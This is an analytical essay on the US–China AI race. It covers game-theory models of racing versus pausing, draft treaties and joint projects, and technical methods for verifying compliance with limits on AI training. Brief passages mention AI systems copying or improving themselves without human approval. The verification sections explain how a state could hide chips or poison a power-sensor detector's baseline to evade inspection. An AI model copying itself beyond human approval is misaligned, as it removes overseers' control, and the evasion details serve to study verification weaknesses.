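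A threshold of 2.16 is low if catastrophe means human extinction, which most people would consider far more than twice as bad as losing a contest between states. But the thresholds depend heavily on the other parameters. If σ is 0.1, so that small advantages count for more, they rise to 1.59 and 8.86. If W is 0.5, so that the loser keeps half the value of winning, the lower threshold falls below zero, the upper falls to 0.58, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Persuading governments that losing would be tolerable could therefore encourage restraint as much as persuading them that AI is dangerous.

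A gap between the states changes the leader and the laggard in opposite ways. The table keeps W at 1 and σ at 0.2.

| Capability gap | Leader pauses whatever the laggard does if C is above | Laggard pauses beside a pausing leader if C is above | Chance of catastrophe if only the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 7% |
| 0.4 | any C | 2.10 | 3% |

When the gap is 0.2, a third larger than the boost from racing, the leader pauses once C exceeds 0.70, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard has a 27% chance of winning if both pause. Racing against a pausing leader raises that chance to 44%, so the laggard races unless C is above 1.57.

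This analysis supports part of the leading-state view. The leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows, and a wide lead limits the damage a reckless laggard can do, since the laggard seldom wins. With a gap of 0.4, the chance of catastrophe is 3% when only the laggard races and 15% when both race.

But the leader can't remove that remaining risk by itself, and its lead makes the laggard race. If C is 1, equal rivals who trusted each other would both pause and there would be no risk, whereas a laggard 0.2 behind would race. If C is 2, states 0.2 apart would both pause even without trust, while equal rivals might still race out of fear. A lead can therefore help or hinder a joint pause, depending on how bad the governments think a catastrophe would be. No one knows how to convert the American lead of six to eight months into this model's units.

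Other work partly supports the picture of a reckless follower. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. They don't find this restraint when hostility is high and the laggard is strong, which may describe China better. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race game in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment shows that people can behave this way without being unusually fond of risk, though volunteers in a game risk far less than governments do.

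A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology. When the rewards of coming first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would be giving up a good chance of winning, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

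The weakest assumption in Roussel and colleagues' model is in how they define a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins, at no risk. This describes careful development better than a moratorium, under which nobody would build superintelligence. A state that expected to gain little from the world as it is would have more reason to break a real moratorium than the model implies.

They also argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. But the players in their model are governments, and the most important one, the US government, has become less fearful. In November 2026 Trump called AI almost completely good. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban that the model supports.

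### Restraint from month to month

A government or company that pauses can start racing again later, and its rival can react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in response to Amodei's call for pacing, models this ongoing choice as a game between two profit-seeking firms.

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Safety, the level of capability that researchers and institutions are ready to handle, advances at a constant speed g, below full speed. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes this level. Beyond it, disaster becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.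 Pacing means that both firms move exactly as fast as safety.

The result falls into one of three regimes, depending on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how dangerous it would be to race from the safety level onwards. The right-hand column uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5).

| Outcome | Condition | Effective hazard in the example |
|---|---|---|
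| Only racing is stable | Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
| Racing and pacing are both stable | Hazard between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing is stable, and racing regardless is not | Hazard above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so if both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that rate, both would rather race than pace. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these two thresholds, the firms face something like a trust dilemma. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, greater danger favours restraint, because a firm that holds back can keep the frontier within safe limits.

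Faster safety research also helps, partly because a firm then gives up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advances almost at full speed, with g at 0.9 in the example, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are easier to restrain too, since the worst risks of a race come later.

If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, the follower races while the leader slows or stops until the two are level. This makes the model awkward to apply to states, because Amodei and the US government both want to keep the American lead. The leader also waits only if safety is not too far behind capability. Otherwise, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to danger, so the leader keeps racing. Delaying the start of pacing can therefore make pacing impossible.

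Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose rivals learn what a firm has built only when it releases the model, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly raced during the lag would gain L(1 − g) over a rival that was pacing. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, that is three months of progress at full speed. The rival could then start racing too, but from behind. Pacing cannot be sustained at low hazard, however short the lag. At intermediate hazard, with a ceiling on the hazard, it survives only if the lag is below a certain length, and at high hazard it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that placing outside evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposed, would help by revealing progress before release.

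This result differs from the finding that information makes races more dangerous because the models let players do different things with information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously, so each can watch for cheating and respond to it. States in an agreement would also need information to detect and respond to cheating, but a system that revealed whether China was complying would probably also reveal how close it was in the race.

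The model's weakest assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Companies can move researchers from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and work on dangerous models may teach people how to control them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only briefly that their results might apply to the United States and China. States could be easier to restrain than firms, because they would lose far more than profits in a catastrophe. But a state may fear conquest more than a company fears losing customers, which could make states harder to restrain.

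### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. Armstrong and his colleagues allow more, and find that extra teams can raise the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to reduce the scope for a moratorium, while Tan argues that his result would hold for any number of players. The main models also leave out sabotage, the threat that MAIM relies on.

The models also assume that each player's progress is independent of the others'. Because Chinese developers learn from American ones, an American slowdown would slow China too. Pausing would then put the United States at less of a disadvantage than the models imply. The race may also continue after one player builds superintelligence, because the loser could still build its own, and an unsafe one could do harm even then.

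These models leave out domestic politics and treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker. In 2026, however, Anthropic slowed down, Google kept releasing AI models and the president refused to slow anyone. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces a four-year election cycle, which may reward a quick success over a safer world later. A treaty that would benefit a country could therefore fail because it would not benefit the country's leader.

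Apart from Tan's treatment of countries that think themselves safer, the models of racing states also assume that both sides judge the danger alike. Under Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, disagreement about the danger can prevent a joint pause. Suppose the states are equal, with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, and China puts C at 1.5 while the United States puts it at 0.5. The United States races whatever China does. China would pause if the United States did, but it races too because its estimate is below the 2.16 at which it would pause alone. Raising China's estimate would change nothing until it passed 2.16, and then only China would pause. For both to pause, the United States would have to raise its estimate above 0.76.

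## What would an international agreement contain?

Governments could agree on anything from a hotline to a worldwide halt, although formal models treat restraint as a single choice. The table orders the main kinds of agreement by how much they require of states.

| Agreement | What states would do | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Warning channels and shared testing | Report accidents and large training runs to each other, and test dangerous models together | Some secrecy |
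| Red lines | Ban particular uses or abilities of AI | Freedom to build certain systems |
| Limits on training | Cap the computing power or pace of AI development | Speed and, for the leader, perhaps part of its lead |
| Joint project | Build the most advanced AI together and nowhere else | National projects |
| Moratorium | Stop advanced development everywhere until it is safe | The benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades |

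*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a moratorium and describes how the United States and China might work up to one. The two presidents would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Officials would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Neither country would have to slow down to take these steps. The steps might even speed up a close race, since each side would learn how near the other was.

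An agreement could go further and set red lines, which prohibit certain AI abilities or uses. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao and Bengio, proposed several at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. For example, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or greatly help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Rivals can accept a ban on AI-designed plagues without settling who should lead in AI. But developers usually discover what a model can do only after training it, so a ban on dangerous abilities may not stop them from building a model that has those abilities.

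### A moratorium led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI, an American non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, the treaty would limit the computing power used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

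| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The caps are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing to train as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap, but nobody could train better ones.

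Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Critics often object that better algorithms make fixed limits on computing power obsolete. Scher and colleagues agree, and cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that would take 16 H100s two years to train at the start would then take them nine days, and a fixed limit would no longer prevent much.

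The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions are also the part of the treaty most likely to fail, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without being noticed.

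The draft is dated in another way. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. If Amodei is right that AI began to speed up its own development in 2026, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing. Scher and his colleagues warned that delay would make this monitoring necessary, and that it would be more intrusive.

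#### Who would gain, and who would decide?

An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Either country could veto any decision. Other states could take part in some discussions but would have no vote, even on amendments, unless the two founders admitted them to the council.

The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. China would gain an equal say and easier access to American chips, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. But China could not train a model to match the best existing American ones. The limits on chip research might also stop it from catching up in chip manufacturing, and it could import chip-making machines only with American consent. The objection that a halt would freeze the present order is therefore largely correct, and it applies even more strongly to countries such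 as India or France, which would lose the right to build frontier AI under rules made by the United States and China. They would have reason to accept only if they thought superintelligence was likely to kill their citizens too.

Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. A member would not need the council's permission to act, but it would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the target, as a non-member, would not be bound by that promise. If the target had nuclear weapons, the danger of escalation would be the same as under MAIM.

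Critics say such treaties bind only the honest party. The draft is open to this criticism because a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and his colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services, which would receive all the data the inspectors collected, and on asylum for whistleblowers. A country that caught the other cheating could respond only by withdrawing from the treaty or using force.

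A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it began dangerous work. These terms might restrain a small country, but they would not restrain the United States or China unless the threat of war did. Scher and his colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as letting each country install a switch that could permanently disable the other's data centres, but left them out of the draft.

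The treaty has no end date. Leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and his colleagues would also want strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Any amendment needs the consent of both founders, so a founder that benefited from the halt could prolong it after these conditions were met.

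### Building advanced AI together

States could agree to develop AI together instead of halting development. Many proposals for doing so are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Some versions of "CERN for AI" would be public laboratories working alongside private companies. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter version, in which a single secure institution would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

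Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN because AGI will be used mainly for commerce. States founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. CERN has nothing to sell, and it publishes its results, which would be dangerous if they explained how to build superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat idea into a draft treaty, presented as a tentative best guess.

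The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip-making (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

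Votes would be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. Forethought expects this to provide most of the benefits of international control while leaving the United States in charge of day-to-day decisions.

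The second requirement, the founders' separate agreement, could keep the United States from making every major decision by itself. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would be just over two-thirds of them. That would be enough to meet the two-thirds threshold if it counted only voting shares. The draft treaty's text includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' agreement.

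Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have switches to shut them all down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. This would guard against the American government seizing the project once it had succeeded. But the weights must be unlocked to use the model, and the safeguard would then depend on hardware that prevents the operator from copying them.

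#### What would keep states in?

Members would receive profits, votes and the right to buy the best chips. In return, they would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap. Non-members in good standing could buy access to some models, and would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate non-members' sovereignty. Everyone else would be excluded from trade in AI.

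Under an agreement, the United States would give up sole control of a technology in which it already leads. Forethought thinks it might agree in order to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, could threaten to withhold chip-making machines. Such threats seem unlikely now, but Forethought argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was about to leave them powerless.

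China could join, but not as a founder, and the United States would already hold a majority. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. This is a small concession, since China would be asked to stop its own frontier projects and depend on one controlled by the United States. If China refused, the race would continue with a larger coalition on the American side.

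Forethought wants the project to train models with perhaps three to ten times more computing power than anyone would otherwise use. This would bring AGI sooner, but the resulting lead would let the project pause for months at a time when the work became dangerous. This is the safety-margin argument applied to a coalition instead of one state, and the members would still have to choose to pause.

A joint project would also be a monopoly and a single point of failure. A thief would need to break into only one organisation, and a hidden flaw in its AI would affect every member at once, with no equally capable independent system to expose it. Forethought concedes that including more countries would make secrets harder to keep and that centralising power makes abuse more likely. It still prefers the monopoly because competition leaves no time for caution. That argument is more persuasive while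 the main danger is loss of control than after researchers have solved alignment, when the main danger may be abuse by the people in charge.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people worldwide to buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies and try to protect foreign shareholders from expropriation. This would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, and foreigners would profit if an American company succeeded, but their governments would have much less protection against American military use of the AI.

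Forethought's draft sets no terms for leaving. A departing member would lose its votes and its access to chips. If the Netherlands left, the project might lose a supplier it could not replace. If the United States left, the other founders could shut down the data centres and withhold their parts of the weights, but they would have to act before American officials removed the shutdown switches. American researchers would also still know how the AI worked.

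### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict that it will happen.

In the scenario that Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises, the agreement comes after AI disrupts jobs and strengthens cyberattacks in the late 2020s, which leads politicians to stop regarding the race as merely commercial. The two governments then take joint control of new chips and search for existing ones, using satellite images and sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the scenario's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, helped to rewrite parts of the scenario. The chips go into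 licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect. The necessary monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Kokotajlo that describes one possible agreement. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other countries would join later. AI development would continue, but the agreement would forbid a runaway intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Developers would have to publish their research, so that no company could hide a breakthrough and no government could secretly train an AI to be loyal to it. Businesses would bid for permits to automate work. People would hand control to AI once researchers were sure that it was aligned.

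Society would still change a great deal under the slowdown in this scenario. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". The scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government supports the rest with a "Citizen's Dividend".

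#### How the deal holds together

The scenario's main defence against cheating is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The newest data centres are in places such as Canada and Mongolia, where each side can reach the other's computers. If the deal collapses, both sides lose their best computers, so a country that leaves cannot immediately use them to race ahead. Alexander calls this "trustless" because it doesn't depend on either government's good faith.

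If the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose hardware, but the published research would survive. The United States would then restart the race having lost much of the lead it had when it signed. If either country suspected that the other was about to leave, it might try to seize or destroy the other's chips first, a danger Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses less than full confidence that the plan is politically feasible, and lists the collapse of the first treaty among the ways it could fail.

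Friedman's main objection is that Washington would refuse a bargain that gave China American algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage, however, would look to Beijing like containment. This is a serious problem under present American policy, whose goal is to keep the lead. It would matter less to an American president who believed that the lead was worth only a few months and that the race might kill everyone. The scenario assumes a scare large enough to produce such a president.

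*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half an agreement, because it explains how each side could destroy the other's computers but not how the two would make decisions. The two governments would have to keep agreeing for more than a decade on how fast AI may advance, and a deadlock could end the deal even if neither cheated. MIRI's draft, by contrast, has a council, vetoes and deadlines for answering complaints.

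Plan A also takes the opposite approach to research from MIRI's by favoring publication. This makes secret breakthroughs less likely, but it gives every efficiency improvement to anyone with undeclared chips. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for ten years, a given level of ability would need about 1/59,000 as much computing. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader asks what would happen if a secret project found a far more efficient, brain-like design. The reply is that such leaps have been rare and that Plan A would not make them more likely. That may be true, but steady progress would also weaken a limit that governments failed to tighten.

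Other critics called the chip tracking Orwellian. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that regulating a specialised industrial product does not require watching the whole population. He is right about large data centres, but if efficient algorithms made a few ordinary computers dangerous, governments could no longer enforce the limits without monitoring homes and offices.

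### Trading access for compliance

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, combined the leading-state and cooperation views in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain to build a coalition. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to keeping chips from non-members that might undermine the first two commitments.

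Under this design, an American lead is useful because it gives other states a reason to accept limits. Countries without an AI industry would gain most, since they would give up little and get access to a technology they could not build. American companies would accept regulation and share some of the proceeds. China would have to choose between joining on terms others had written and doing without the coalition's chips. A member that left would get no new chips, but those it already had would work for several more years, so the penalty would take effect slowly.

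The bargain loses value as chips become less scarce, and China's low orders for H200s suggest that it already values independence more than access to American chips. That would also weaken the incentives in Forethought's project and MIRI's treaty, both of which reward members with chips. A coalition that waited until Chinese factories caught up would have much less to offer, while one that acted sooner would be asking China to let its chipmakers lose their best customers in return for a supply that Washington has cut off before.

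## Could compliance be checked?

As of 2026, governments can probably find one another's largest AI data centres, but they cannot reliably tell what the chips inside are computing or rule out smaller hidden sites. They therefore cannot yet reliably verify that others are complying with a limit on AI training. Researchers have designed methods for most of this task and tested a few.

Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is hiding more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false report about a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one (invented figures). A cheat would then build a hidden one, so the whole system would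 be only 30% effective.

Inspectors would follow chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no space. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early chip-based scheme that combined records kept inside data centres with monitoring of the chip supply chain, and excluded consumer devices.

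### Counting chips from the factory onward

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later visit a random sample to check that the chips are where their owners say. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider such tracking technically sufficient for new chips, since governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor.

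That would require access to Chinese factories too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so leaving Huawei out would miss only a small share of the world's new chips, but that share could still supply a secret project.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings that house 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

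Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Customs records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Under an agreement, governments could get a more accurate count by demanding sales records and declarations from owners, but people who bought smuggled chips would have the most reason not to declare them.

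### What are the chips computing?

Inspectors on site could count chips, examine cables and install cameras that reveal tampering. They could confirm that a chip was present or switched off, but not whether a running chip was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

Shavit proposed re-running samples of the training that developers declare. Each chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time, and the developer would record the data and settings that led from one snapshot to the next. An inspector would pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it on trusted chips and check whether it produced the next snapshot. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge records of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests. AI chips also don't always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation,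 so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

Re-running can check only the work that an operator declares. To find undeclared work, inspectors could watch the data that enters and leaves a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that would sit on every cable to the outside world. It would turn the traffic into hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, and send only those to the inspectors. The operator would store the original traffic. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would compare it with the declared work.

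If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks will find a false record 96% of the time, however much traffic there is. The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not prevent the training. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk or installing a hidden transmitter.

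The barrier does not have to be perfect. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a secret link carrying five kilobits a second would take over three years to transmit a model with 70 billion parameters. Inspectors could also limit data flow inside a data centre. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, so a cap on traffic between small groups of chips could stop them from training one while still letting them run finished models. Better ways of training across distant sites would make such caps less effective. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, cautiously assume that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training in one.

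#### Tests of power sensors

A chip's electricity use also gives clues about what it is computing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Without any examples of training, software learned the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

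Kimpson tested a single chip working on a small model, and did not test whether an operator could beat the detector by adjusting the disguise. At the same false alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method. Inspectors need a recording of permitted work to set the alarm's threshold, and an operator could slip some training into it. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recording made one kind of hidden training undetectable. The alarm still went off during ordinary training and not during permitted work, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

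Two other teams used labelled examples to teach their software to recognise training. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) with 98%. When operators used disguises that were new to the software, detection fell as low as 43% in one case, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored theirs to at least 98% with a second test. All three projects suggest that sensors can work, but nobody has yet shown that they work against a government with years to prepare.

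#### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips already have security features that inspectors could use. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read in full. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Designers could also make chips slow down unless they regularly received a new licence, so hidden chips would soon become useless.

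These methods would give inspectors the most detail, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after sale. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures. China would also have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust features designed by Huawei.

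A more ambitious proposal would prevent large training runs from starting until every party has approved them with a cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists. Its open questions include what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

### Could a state hide enough chips?

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Rows of cooling towers look out of place beside such a small building. In one test, an automated satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

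Electricity records are less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Inspectors would also need to get the records from utilities, and a cheating government could falsify them. Neither method shows who is using a site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal this.

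Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) in one year. This is an assumed round figure for a frontier-scale model, and it equals the threshold in Forethought's draft for a joint project. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.2 × 10²² in a year, so the state would need about 32,000 chips running at that rate without interruption, or about 79,000 if they averaged 40% of it, which is also an assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so this project would draw 41 to 103 MW.

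The table compares this project with two smaller ones. The second row uses the estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Training run | Chips needed for one year | Power | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 to 79,000 | 41 to 103 MW | Probably, if it is in one place and undisguised |
| The same ability four years later, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 390 to 980 | 0.5 to 1.3 MW | Probably not |
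| 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty | 32 to 79 | 0.04 to 0.1 MW | No |

Counting chips could not expose even the largest of these projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power at 2.7 million H100-equivalents from the supply of chips and 2.8 million from the demand for them. The two estimates differ by more than the whole secret project would need, and even this close a match may be luck, since the demand estimate is largely guesswork. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips are 1.3 million apart, about 17 to 41 times what the project would need. In April 2026, correcting a single error in its data changed Epoch's world total by around a million.

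Inspectors would therefore have to find the building. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state tried to conceal its sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A state might put the chips underground, or power them with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, which Scher and Thiergart note can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It might also spread 79,000 chips over 20 sites that drew about 5 MW each. Each method would cost more and involve more people who might reveal the sites.

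How easily a violation could be detected therefore depends heavily on the size of the cap. A rival would have a fair chance of noticing a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be a big industrial project, but a run just above MIRI's cap would need only a few dozen chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that detecting smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computing. Because better algorithms will gradually let smaller projects achieve the same results, they expect verification to provide time to build defences, not to prevent violations indefinitely.

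### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal violations that sensors miss, and getting this information from them requires no new technology. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. They could also meet staff regularly in person, so that an employee could report a violation without having to find a safe way to make contact. They could offer rewards and anonymity to employees who come forward. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without the other government's consent.

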